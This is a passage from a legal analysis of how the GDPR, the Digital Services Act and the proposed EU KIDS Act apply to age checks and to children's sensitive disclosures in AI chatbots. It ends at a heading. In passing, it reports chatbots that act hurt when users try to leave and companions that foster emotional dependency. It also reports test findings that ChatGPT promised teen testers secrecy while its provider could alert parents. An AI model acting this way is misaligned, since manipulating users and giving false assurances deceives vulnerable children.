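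7. Automated decision-making: anyone whose age the system gets wrong has a remedy, with human intervention where necessary.
8. Data protection by design and by default: the provider considers the most privacy-preserving technology available, such as checks that run on the user's own device.
9. Security: the provider expects breaches and limits what they can expose, ideally by keeping no record of the data used for the check.
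10. Accountability: the provider documents who is responsible for each step, and authorities can audit it.

The second and fifth principles tend to conflict, since the least intrusive method is usually the easiest to trick. The EDPB resolves this according to risk. A provider that checked everyone's age before showing risk-free content suitable for all ages would fail the proportionality test. But for high-risk processing, the EDPB has serious doubts about self-declaration, which depends mostly on the user's goodwill.

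For Fennel, self-declaration is a sensible start because a wrong age has limited consequences. The company can ask for a date of birth, work out when the pupil will reach the relevant ages, and then delete the date of birth. Scanning every pupil's face would be hard to justify under the second principle, and it could not reliably tell whether someone is 15 or 16.

Fennel's company should still act on what it learns about users' ages. If a pupil who registered as 16 asks for help with "my first year at secondary school", an employee who reads the flagged chat has good reason to ask her age again. Searching every conversation for such hints would be a new purpose that needs its own assessment and an explanation in the privacy notice, and it is probably too much for a list about fractions.

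A companion app that offers sexual role play to adults needs a different age check. Self-declaration fails the fifth principle because a 14-year-old can get in by entering a false age. Predicting age from conversations alone works too late, because she will already have had some of the conversations that the check should prevent. The app should therefore require proof of age before the first chat, and a single-use "over 18" token reveals the least about the user.

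Some adults will have no token, or no phone that can hold one, and the principles require an alternative for them where reasonably possible. An outside verifier could estimate their age from an image of their face, let through those who look 25 or older, and ask the rest for a document showing their age. The verifier should send the app only a yes or no and delete the images. A person should review disputed results. The company would also need a DPIA, which the EDPB considers necessary for age assurance in many cases.

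OpenAI's system does well on some of these principles and poorly on others. Most users never have to show a document, adults can appeal, and OpenAI does not receive the selfie. But the system infers age from the topics people discuss, and the third principle is meant to stop age checks from becoming another means of profiling. An adult who objects to the inference can write to OpenAI. If her account has the option, she can also avoid the inference by giving Persona a selfie or a document, though some people will reasonably prefer the inference.

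### What the TikTok decision left open

The EDPB's doubts about self-declaration come from the TikTok dispute. Its *Binding Decision 2/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) concerned design practices affecting users aged 13 to 17 and some questions about children under 13, whom TikTok's terms excluded. TikTok asked new users for their date of birth and later removed some children under 13, for instance when other people reported them.

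The Board doubted that TikTok's age checks were effective. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the decision, children could easily get around the check at sign-up, and TikTok did not apply the later measures systematically enough. The law firm Noerr points out that the Board tied its doubts to this case, particularly the seriousness of the risks and the large number of vulnerable people affected. A birth-date question that is too weak for a social network with millions of teenagers may therefore still be adequate for Fennel.

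Yet the EDPB concluded that it lacked the information to decide whether TikTok's age checks complied with Article 25(1) during the period in question, and told the DPC to reflect this in its final decision. Regulators applying Article 25 judge a company against the state of the art, so they have to know what alternatives existed at the time and what they cost. The EDPB added that companies must review their age checks regularly as technology changes.

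Ireland's DPC fined TikTok €345 million for failures that included making accounts public by default and using designs that steered children towards less private choices. The fine wasn't a penalty for a weak age gate, although people sometimes describe it that way. However, the DPC found TikTok responsible for neglecting the risks that public accounts posed to under-13s who had got in. A chatbot company therefore has to plan for children who get past its age check, even if the check is lawful.

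In its *Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited* (2023), the DPC also did not decide the legal basis for processing child users' data, and expressly left that question to any other investigation.

### When an account turns out to belong to a child

A provider can learn a user's age from an appeal, a parent's email, a classmate's report or the chat itself. These sources differ in reliability, and a malicious report from a classmate should not be enough to get an account deleted. The provider should start with reversible steps, such as turning on the protections for minors, pausing any processing that depends on the user's consent, and asking the user to confirm their age. The GDPR's Recital 71 discourages purely automated decisions with serious effects on children, so a person should review the case before the provider permanently closes an account.

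What follows depends on how old she is and what she was using:

- She is old enough for the service, but too young to consent alone. If a 14-year-old in Munich told Fennel she was 16 and turned on the profile, the company should switch it off and offer to ask a parent. She keeps the homework help. If no parent agrees within a few weeks, the company deletes the profile.
- She is old enough to consent, but the service took her for an adult. A 17-year-old in ChatGPT belongs in the teen version. If she agreed to personalised ads on the strength of a notice written for adults, OpenAI should stop using that consent.
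- She is too young for the service. If the terms exclude 11-year-olds, the provider should close her account and delete her data. Parental consent would help only if the provider is willing to admit her and has a version that is safe for her.

In the third case, the provider should explain the decision in words an 11-year-old understands and give her a short time to appeal or save her schoolwork. If she has just written that she wants to hurt herself, the provider should tell her where to get help before it closes the chat, because locking her out abruptly might be the worst thing it could do, even if that complies with the terms.

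OpenAI promises to investigate when someone reports that a child under 13 has provided personal data and to delete the data "if appropriate". It doesn't explain when deletion would be inappropriate. Article 17(3) does allow a company to keep data it needs for a legal claim or to meet a legal obligation, but a provider relying on such an exception should identify it and keep only the data it covers, not the whole chat history.

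When a provider deletes a child's account, it should also delete the material she uploaded, any copies of her data held elsewhere, and anything it inferred about her, such as her advertising interests or a profile derived from her chats. Under Article 19, it must tell the companies it disclosed the data to that the data has been erased, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider may need to keep a small record to stop her from registering again, such as a scrambled version of her email address with an expiry date, but it does not need to keep her selfie for this.

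A provider that discovers a user is younger than it thought cannot undo past processing, or repair an invalid consent by switching to legitimate interests afterwards. It can still stop using the data, erase the results, and record when it discovered the mistake and how quickly it acted. Training is the hardest case because deleting a child's chats does not change a model already trained on them, though the provider can remove them from the dataset before the next training run.

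## The legal basis for the age check itself

A provider that wants to find its underage users has to check everyone, including adults who gain little from the check. Predicting an age from chats, reading a passport and even receiving the answer "over 18" from a phone all count as processing personal data if the provider can link the result to an account. Checking age is also a different purpose from answering questions, so it needs its own legal basis.

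To estimate users' ages, OpenAI relies on a legal obligation where one exists and otherwise on legitimate interests. This order is defensible, but few laws in force clearly oblige a chatbot provider to check ages.

### Legal obligation, legitimate interests or consent

Legal obligation is the most convenient basis for a provider, because users have no consent to withdraw and no right to object under Article 21. The GDPR therefore requires the obligation to come from EU law or the law of an EU country to which the provider is subject, and the purpose of the processing to follow from that law (Article 6(3)). The law must also be proportionate and in the public interest, and it should be clear and precise enough for people to foresee its effects (Recital 41). It doesn't have to describe every step, but it must impose a duty, so a law that only permits age checks isn't enough, and neither is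 a recommendation. In a 2014 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection authorities said that the controller should not have undue discretion over how to comply.

If a statute required companion apps to verify that a user is at least 18 before the first chat, and to keep only the result, companies could rely on legal obligation as the basis for the check, provided the measure was proportionate. A statute that only required them to "protect minors" would be a doubtful basis for scanning faces, since a company could also comply by making its app safe for everyone.

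Italy's AI law falls somewhere between these two. Article 4 doesn't prescribe an age check, but a provider can't obtain parental consent for users under 14 without some idea of which users they are. The GDPR's implied duty to check age before relying on a child's consent supports asking for a pupil's date of birth before she turns on Fennel's profile, but it hardly supports analysing every user's conversations for signs that they are young.

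For most chatbot providers, legitimate interests is therefore the only remaining legal basis. Nobody in the Meta case had explained to the CJEU how a user's age could justify collecting data, so a provider should write down what it will do with the result of the age check, such as switching off sexual role play for anyone under 18. When it checks an adult's age, the children it wants to protect are third parties, and Article 6(1)(f) allows it to rely on their interests. The benefit to a child whose own age is checked counts only in the balancing test, as in the Instagram case.

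Users can object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing based on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override theirs. A provider can usually insist on some proof of age, because 14-year-olds would otherwise object to avoid the check. It has less reason to insist on a particular method. For example, a man whose facial scars make the software unreliable has good grounds to object to a face scan, but not to showing a token instead.

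Consent is a poor basis for a compulsory check. If the service is offered directly to children, a child below the age of digital consent needs a parent's agreement, so the provider would have to know her age before it could get valid consent to check it. An adult's consent isn't freely given if refusing means losing the service. Consent is more useful for choosing between methods, because a user who can prove her age with a token, a document or a selfie can freely choose the selfie.

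### When a face scan becomes biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A photo of a face is therefore not automatically biometric data, as Recital 51 confirms. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies.

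On the usual reading, Article 9 does not apply to software that estimates age from an image of a face and then deletes the image, because the software doesn't need to identify the person. Article 9 applies if the company also turns the face into a template, a set of numbers that can be used to recognise the same person later, and keeps it to stop a refused child from trying again.

Software that compares a selfie with a passport portrait checks whether both show the same person. The EDPB's guidelines on facial recognition by the police treat this one-to-one matching as processing of special category data. When a user unlocks an age token with a fingerprint or face and the matching happens only on their phone, the chatbot's provider receives no biometric data.

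If Article 9 applies, the provider needs one of its exceptions as well as a legal basis under Article 6. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. The realistic ones are explicit consent and a law that serves a substantial public interest and contains specific safeguards. Without such a law, the provider has to ask for explicit consent and offer an alternative that doesn't involve matching faces.

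In March 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined an age-verification company €950,000 over its digital identity app. Osborne Clarke's *Age Verification* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that people had to submit a face scan to create an account and had no other way to verify their age. The company made a lasting biometric template from the scan and used it for authentication and identification. The AEPD found no valid legal basis for processing this special category data and imposed €500,000 of the fine for that breach.

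The company's other breaches were obtaining consent through pre-ticked boxes and keeping biometric templates, location data and data from the checks for too long. These are familiar mistakes in data protection. A single age check doesn't require keeping a biometric template afterwards, and it is hard to see why it would require storing a location.

The AEPD did not fine any of the services that used the company's age checks, and none of them took part in the case. Osborne Clarke warns that this could change if a complaint or investigation targets both the verifier and the service using it. A chatbot provider that hires an outside verifier should therefore find out whether the verifier creates templates, how long it keeps them, and what happens to a user who refuses a scan. A provider that chose the verifier and required everyone to use it cannot leave these questions to the verifier.

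ChatGPT's appeals process raises a similar question when Persona asks for both a selfie and an identity document. If Persona matches the selfie to the document, it needs an exception under Article 9. An adult who refuses the check stays in the teen version without the adult features. An EU age token would give adults a freer choice.

### When the software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Age prediction is often fully automated, so whether Article 22 applies usually depends on the effect on the user.

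Moving an adult to a version without romantic role play probably isn't significant enough if she can reverse it with a selfie. Closing a paid account and deleting two years of conversations because its owner looks 16 could be. Misclassifying a vulnerable 16-year-old as an adult may also matter more than it seems, because if her parent stops receiving safety alerts, she loses protection she may urgently need.

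Where Article 22 applies, the provider may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the user, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the user explicitly consents. Legitimate interests can be a legal basis for the processing under Article 6, but they are not an exception under Article 22. A provider that relies on contract or explicit consent must at least let users obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. If the decision uses special category data such as a face match, the provider can rely only on explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

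A provider does not avoid Article 22 by hiring an outside verifier. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's automated score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it to decide about a contract. By the same reasoning, a verifier's estimate of "under 18" could be the decision if the chatbot's provider always follows it. The safest course is to have a trained employee with the authority to overrule the software review contested results before any serious consequence.

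### Whether the Digital Services Act helps

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can access to take appropriate and proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. The Act defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Private conversations with a chatbot are not disseminated to the public, so a standalone chatbot such as Fennel is probably not an online platform. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) placed such services in a regulatory grey zone.

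An assistant built into a social network is easier to classify, because the Commission's guidelines on Article 28 expressly call for safeguards around chatbots integrated into platforms. A companion app may also be a platform if its users publish characters for strangers to talk to. Article 28 exempts micro and small enterprises, so Fennel's company would probably be exempt anyway.

Since August 2026, ChatGPT has had stricter duties under the Digital Services Act, including those in Articles 34 and 35 on assessing and reducing risks. Because these articles apply to very large search engines as well as very large platforms, they don't establish whether ChatGPT is also covered by Article 28, which applies only to platforms.

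Even for a platform, the legal obligation in Article 28 is a weak basis for an age check. Under Article 28(3), complying with the article does not oblige a platform to process additional personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. In *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) also considers it unclear whether age verification will be voluntary or mandatory.

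However, the Commission's enforcement suggests that some platforms do need to check age. In April 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Act by failing to keep under-13s off Facebook and Instagram, which Meta could hardly do without an age check. The Commission's guidelines also call for age verification on high-risk platforms, such as those showing pornography. Such a platform can argue that an age check is the only effective way to comply with Article 28(1). The provider of a general chatbot can give everyone the safer settings by default, so it would do better to rely on legitimate interests and carry out the balancing test properly.

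### The EU age-verification app

In *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* of 29 April 2026, the European Commission recommended that every EU country make an age-verification app available by 31 December 2026, on its own or inside the country's digital identity wallet. The recommendation is not binding and does not require any chatbot provider to accept the app.

The Commission provides a blueprint for an age-verification app, with technical specifications and open-source software that each country can adapt. Like other digital age credentials, the app returns only true or false when a service checks whether the user is over a given age, such as 15 or 18. Osborne Clarke describes the design as "double-blind", meaning the issuer does not know which service the user is using and the service does not know who the user is. The Commission will publish lists of issuers and apps that services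 can trust.

The app's answer is personal data once a provider stores it with an account, so the provider still needs a legal basis. Legitimate interests is easier to defend when the provider uses the app, because it learns so little about the user. Once most users have the app, a company that insists on a passport scan will struggle to show that the scan is necessary.

The app would help Fennel less than it would help a companion app for adults. Proof that a girl in Munich is over 15 does not show that she is 16 and can consent alone, so the German version would also need a threshold of 16.

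The recommendation also affects whether a provider can rely on a national law as the source of a legal obligation. The Commission considers that EU countries may set minimum ages for products and services, but may not impose age-verification duties on online platforms, because the Digital Services Act already harmonises this area. Countries must also notify the Commission of draft technical rules for online services and wait at least three months before adopting them. Under CJEU case law, rules adopted without notification are unenforceable against individuals. A provider that scans faces because an unnotified national law requires it might therefore have no legal obligation to rely on. The notification rule can also apply to laws covering chatbots that aren't platforms, although the harmonisation argument does not.

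FPF mentions security flaws in the version of the app that the Commission launched in early April. On 20 November, *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* reported that the apps were still unfinished, with less than six weeks until the deadline.

### The proposed KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. On 17 September the Commission proposed one as part of the KIDS Act, COM(2026) 681. The proposal has more than 40 articles and covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores, AI companions and what it calls general conversational chatbots. It would apply wherever the provider is based.

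In the Commission's final proposal, the age of 15 applies only to accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms with certain risky features, such as recommendations based on profiling or contact with strangers. Dreyer points out that every platform with a large audience has at least one of these features. Two days before the Commission presented the proposal, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* reported on an earlier draft that would also have kept under-15s away from chatbots and games.

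| User | Social networks and video-sharing platforms | AI companions and general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own; limited access through a parent's account to video services designed for young children | Use only through parental tools |
| 13 or 14 | A restricted account that a parent sets up and supervises, for at most an hour a day | Use under the protective design rules |
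| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, under the protective design rules | Use under the protective design rules |
| Shown to be 18 or over | The rules for minors no longer apply | The rules for minors no longer apply |

The rules for chatbots are in Article 14. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring. A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game would not be allowed to start automatically or appear prominently, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily.

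Companions and general chatbots would have the same duties, so a provider would gain little by arguing that its product is an assistant rather than a friend. The line between warmth and dependency is hard to draw. Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. None of these messages is obviously harmful on its own, but after months she may rely on the app more than on people.

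Article 14 would also restrict the reuse of information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. A chatbot could, for example, remember that a boy wrote about suicide the evening before. Roeingh describes the restriction once as a default and once as a prohibition. If Fennel counts as a general conversational chatbot, a default would still let a pupil turn on the profile of her weak spots, while a prohibition would rule it out even if she or her mother consented.

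*Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the protective design rules would apply to every user unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18. An adult mistaken for a child would then lose some features, and users whose age is uncertain would be protected.

Under this rule, a provider that gives everyone the protected version does not have to check anyone's age. It does have to check if it chooses to offer adults a chatbot that remembers them. But a condition for offering a feature is not quite a legal obligation, so the provider might still need to rely on legitimate interests for that check, or on consent if the adult freely asks for it.

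Chapter V sets out when age checks would be mandatory, when a provider would have to use age verification, and when other methods such as age estimation would be enough. A mandatory check under that chapter would give a provider a much stronger case for relying on legal obligation as its legal basis than anything in the Digital Services Act, provided the final wording is precise and proportionate.

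Social networks and video-sharing platforms would have six months to check whether existing account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check where they are already highly certain, for example because of the account's opening date or stored credit card details. Dreyer describes these rules for social networks and video platforms, so the six-month period may not apply to an AI company.

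The KIDS Act would leave Article 8 of the GDPR unchanged, so national ages of digital consent would still apply. Authorities under the EU's AI Act would supervise the rules for AI companions and general chatbots, while data protection authorities would remain responsible for personal data. A provider's age check could therefore satisfy its AI supervisor and still lead to a data protection case over the check's legal basis.

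The EU KIDS Act is not law yet. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, still have to settle their positions. The Commission has invited comments through its notice *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. Until the Act takes effect, no provider can cite it as a legal obligation.

### Whether the checks are necessary

The European Commission first makes a market argument for its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which would replace diverging national rules with a single age for social media accounts and give children similar protection across the EU. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also argued that the Act reverses the burden of proof by requiring platforms to show that they are safe by design. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* quotes her as saying that it would put parents "back in the driving seat". According to Euractiv's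 *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which would reduce the risk of emotional dependence.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, strongly supports EU-wide rules to protect young people online, but he disputes how much age checking they require. In Opinion 36/2026 of 12 November, he warned that the proposal would in practice encourage age checks across all kinds of everyday services, including some that people need to take part in society. He asked lawmakers to examine which specific functions require a check. He argued that protection does not necessarily mean exclusion, and that safe design for everyone or tools for parents might work equally well.

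Some of that criticism fits chatbots better than other services. A chatbot that acts hurt when its user wants to leave is bad for a lonely 50-year-old too, and a provider can remove that behaviour without knowing anyone's age. Sexual role play is harder to remove for everyone, since many adults want it, and a provider can't make it suitable for a 13-year-old. Long-term memory falls between these two cases. Under the proposal as Galissaire describes it, adults who want a chatbot to remember them may have to prove their age. There could be a great many of them, so even a default that seems mild could lead to the widespread checking that the EDPS fears.

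He also pointed out that people can get round age checks with the Tor browser or a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A measure that children regularly evade may only appear to keep them safe. LaCasse reports that Australia's online safety regulator found in August that teenagers were getting round the country's social media ban fairly easily. A chatbot provider whose users have accounts can make this harder by also checking the country where the user registered or pays, but this uses more data.

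The EDPS also does not consider the technology mature. He wants the age checks, like the proofs of custody, to wait until suitable tools are available throughout the EU. This is his most practical objection, and lawmakers could meet it by tying the start date to the rollout of the apps. Otherwise, companies would have to use face scans and passport images, the methods that cause the most trouble under Article 9.

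Privacy groups and industry raise related concerns. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schmon (2026) argues in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that age gates would undermine the privacy of all users. The technology lobby CCIA Europe told Reuters that large collections of identity credentials and data linking children to parents would attract criminals. The lobby's members have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the security risk is real wherever a company stores documents. The risk is much smaller with an app that sends only a true-or-false answer on whether the user is old enough.

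The technology researcher Michael Veale has criticised the proposal because it could force even harmless providers to check ages and could endanger children in difficult families (Meineck, 2026, *Vier unbequeme Fragen an den Kids Act*). The Commission published an impact analysis of about 80 pages to answer such doubts. Meineck (2026, *EU-Kommission spielt Gefahren für Grundrechte herunter*) finds that the Commission plays down the dangers in it and ignores less intrusive measures. If that is right, it is also a legal weakness, because a law can supply a legal basis under Article 6(3) only if it is proportionate, and a court reviewing the age checks would want to know why milder measures were not enough.

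## Health, sexuality and other sensitive disclosures in chats

Fennel's plan gives legitimate interests as the legal basis for its safety filter. When a pupil writes that she cuts herself, processing that message also requires an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Without one, Article 9 prohibits processing data about someone's health, sex life or sexual orientation, or data that reveal religious beliefs. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21), the CJEU confirmed in 2023 that a controller using health data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

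Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the exceptions, and neither contract nor legitimate interests is among them. OpenAI relies on those two bases to answer prompts and monitor chats, but they can't justify processing a message about self-harm on their own. The legal scholar Korff (2024) objected when the EDPB's draft guidelines appeared to suggest that legitimate interests could cover sensitive data under additional conditions.

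### How often minors confide in chatbots

Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) covers 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. In France, 35% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used AI to talk about intimate or personal subjects, as did 40% of those aged 13 and 14, 38% of those aged 15 and 16, and 56% of those aged 17 and 18. Across all ages, the share was higher in Germany (63%) and Ireland (62%) than in France (48%). These figures include advice on arguments with friends, much of which reveals nothing that Article 9 protects.

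American surveys with narrower questions find lower figures. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Young adults in the RAND sample did so more often than teenagers.

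Of the young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody that they did. In France, only 32% of young people consider themselves well informed about what happens to the information they confide to AI, according to CNIL's *Les jeunes européens & l'IA conversationnelle* (2026), a summary of the Ipsos BVA survey. A provider that wants informed consent from young users therefore needs to explain in detail what happens to their information.

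### How far Article 9 reaches

A message such as "I make myself sick after meals" is plainly health data, which the GDPR defines to include mental health. Many disclosures are less direct. A boy might ask how to introduce his boyfriend to his grandparents, or a girl might ask how to revise for exams while fasting for Ramadan. Neither child states a sexual orientation or religion, but anyone reading the chat could infer it.

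The CJEU has held that Article 9 covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred. In *OT* (C-184/20), a 2022 case from Lithuania, Article 9 applied because publishing the name of someone's partner online could reveal that person's sexual orientation. The compliance company Legiscope explains that in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in 2024, the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even where no prescription was necessary. The Court did not require certainty that customers were buying the medicines for themselves.

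The Meta judgment extends the category further. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) notes that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whatever the controller's aim. A provider that wrongly labels a girl's account "eating disorder" after she researches anorexia for a school essay is therefore processing health data about her. Under the operative part published by FRA, the prohibition also protects people other than the user. If she writes that her friend Lea is bulimic, the chat also contains Lea's health data.

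The CJEU also held in *Case C-252/21* that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the sensitive items at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. A chat history with forty questions about fractions and one about self-harm could be such a set. The provider might argue that it can separate messages because it receives them one at a time, but it would then need a system that does so.

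### Text the provider did not ask for

If a pupil mentions their health in a homework app's free-text box, the provider can argue that it never asked for this information and that merely receiving it should not make Article 9 apply. Fieldfisher's *Please do not read, it's sensitive*, a law firm's comment on the Advocate General's opinion in the Meta case, calls it absurd to make companies search their data for sensitive content only to delete it. Such searches, though meant to protect people, would involve more analysis of their private lives.

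Some official sources support a narrower reading of Article 9. The EDPB's guidelines on video surveillance do not treat footage of a person in a wheelchair as special category data unless the controller uses it to deduce something about health. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), the CJEU applied Article 9 to search engines only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant checking results after someone complained.

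In December 2025, in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), the Court of Justice required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A user had posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services, and the operator was responsible even though it had not written the advertisement. Publishing an advertisement is far more harmful than answering a private message, so the same duty does not automatically apply to chats.

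None of these cases concerned a chatbot, and the narrow reading fits chatbots poorly. Unlike a company that stores encrypted files, a chatbot uses the meaning of what it receives. Its answer to "I make myself sick after meals" depends on that meaning, and a safety filter exists to recognise it. Fennel's company should assume that Article 9 applies at least whenever its software responds to or labels a sensitive disclosure. A regulator would have little reason to insist on Article 9 for a passing mention of a headache, though the Court has set no minimum. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) concluded that sensitive data remained a difficult issue for digital services even after the judgment.

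### Explicit consent, and who gives it for a child

Explicit consent is the most realistic exception for an ordinary conversation. It requires an express statement, such as ticking a box beside a sentence that names the sensitive data and says how the provider will use them. A child who types "I think I'm gay" has not given explicit consent, because they are sharing a fact without agreeing to any use of it.

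The provider has to ask for consent before a pupil sends the first sensitive message, because receiving the message already involves processing it. Fennel could say: "If you tell Fennel about your health, sexuality or religion, we will use it to answer you. You can say no and still get help with homework." A pupil who refuses may mention her eating disorder anyway. Fennel could then give a fixed reply with a helpline number and delete the message at once, but it would have to process the message to recognise it, and consent can't cover that processing because she refused it.

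The GDPR is also unclear about who consents for a child. Article 8 refers only to consent under Article 6(1)(a), not to explicit consent under Article 9. If a provider relies on contract to answer prompts and needs explicit consent only for the sensitive ones, Article 8, read literally, would not require a parent's agreement. The child's capacity to consent would depend on national law or on how well she understands the request. It would be odd if ordinary data processed with consent, such as a list of misspelt words, had more protection than a disclosure about self-harm, so the cautious course is to apply the same national age to both kinds of consent.

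The parent of a 14-year-old girl in Munich would then authorise the processing of sensitive data in general terms when the account is set up, because asking at the moment of disclosure would reveal what the girl had just confided. Neither the parent nor the girl can consent for Lea, whose bulimia the girl mentioned in a chat. No exception under Article 9(2) fits Lea's data well, but the provider can at least keep the data out of profiles and memory. Reusing such messages for training needs its own exception.

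### The other exceptions

Articles 6 and 9 both allow processing to protect a person's vital interests, but Article 9(2)(c) also requires the person to be "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". An unconscious child meets that condition, but a 15-year-old who is typing in full sentences may not, unless his age or state of mind makes him incapable.

The exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public" does not apply to a private chat. IEU Monitoring summarises the Meta judgment as holding that entering information into an app does not make it public unless the user has explicitly chosen beforehand to open it to an unlimited number of people. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* describes a similarly restrictive approach in the later case. A teenager who sends three friends a link to her chat has not made that choice. If she posts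 the chat on an open forum, the exception might cover the post, but not the rest of her chat history.

Article 9(2)(g) allows processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and contain suitable and specific safeguards. This would be the best exception for crisis detection, because it would not depend on a distressed child's agreement. But a provider has to point to such a law, because the public interest in preventing suicide is not enough on its own.

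The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a fairly close fit in its condition for safeguarding children, which can apply without consent where asking for it would defeat the purpose. In Germany, section 22 of the Federal Data Protection Act lets private organisations process sensitive data where a substantial public interest makes it strictly necessary and outweighs the person's interests. The section does not mention chatbots, and a court could find it too general to support scanning every teenager's messages. OpenAI's duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks to users' well-being has a similar weakness, because the Act sets no safeguards for reading health disclosures.

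Article 9 has an exception for health care, but it applies only when a professional bound by secrecy, or someone working under that professional's responsibility, processes the data. A helpline run by psychologists could qualify, but a general chatbot could not, even if its answers sound like a therapist's.

### A 15-year-old who writes that he wants to die

A boy in Munich has been asking ChatGPT whether he might be gay. He and his father have linked their accounts. One evening the boy writes that he would rather die than have his father find out.

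OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people who review what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI was then still working out when to call the emergency services, and gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it can't reach a parent.

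Each step needs its own combination of basis and exception:

| Step | Basis under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the message and having a person review it | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent given in advance, or a sufficiently specific law on substantial public interest |
| Showing him help in the chat | Contract or legitimate interests | The same, or vital interests if his life is in danger and he cannot consent |
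| Alerting his father | Vital interests | Vital interests if he cannot consent, otherwise explicit consent given when they linked the accounts |
| Calling the emergency services | Vital interests | Vital interests if he cannot consent, otherwise a suitable law |

Detecting a crisis is the hardest step to justify, because vital interests don't cover scanning everyone's chats. If the provider relies on consent, the filter must ignore anyone who refuses. In countries without a suitable law, a provider must either rely on an exception that may not apply or run no filter. Regulators are unlikely to prefer that it run no filter. Lawmakers could remove the doubt with a narrow provision that permits crisis detection and forbids using the results for anything else.

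Offering the child help in the chat is much easier to defend than alerting someone else, because nobody else learns what the child wrote. The chatbot can ask whether the child is safe now, give a helpline number and encourage the child to contact a trusted adult.

For the alert, OpenAI relies on vital interests, which suits a boy in immediate danger. It is less clear whether he meets the condition of being incapable of consenting. At 15 he is below Germany's age of digital consent, while a boy of the same age in Lyon could consent alone. Read literally, the condition could make an emergency alert easier to justify in Munich than in Lyon, which can't be the law's purpose. An explicit agreement to alerts when the accounts are linked would help in both cities, provided the boy can later withdraw it. He can unlink his ChatGPT account, but ChatGPT then notifies his father, which may deter the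 boy from doing so.

The vital interests basis also fits some alerts better than others. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports an OpenAI representative as saying that the company alerts parents to perceived risks, including eating disorders, and has committed to doing so within an hour. Anorexia can be fatal, but a girl who skips lunch for two weeks does not necessarily have a life-threatening condition.

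The article reports tests by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 450 prompts produced only two alerts. Psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource, though a helpline number is often enough without an alert. More than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts during conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours, but Common Sense Media said that some had been linked for more than three hours.

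Missed alerts weaken the legal case for the whole system, because a provider that reads children's most private messages has to show that doing so protects them. A senior director at Common Sense Media also said that ChatGPT assured testers it would not tell anyone about their conversations. If a chatbot promises secrecy while its provider may alert a parent, the provider has a problem meeting the GDPR's fairness and transparency requirements, whichever exception it relies on.

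### What the father should learn

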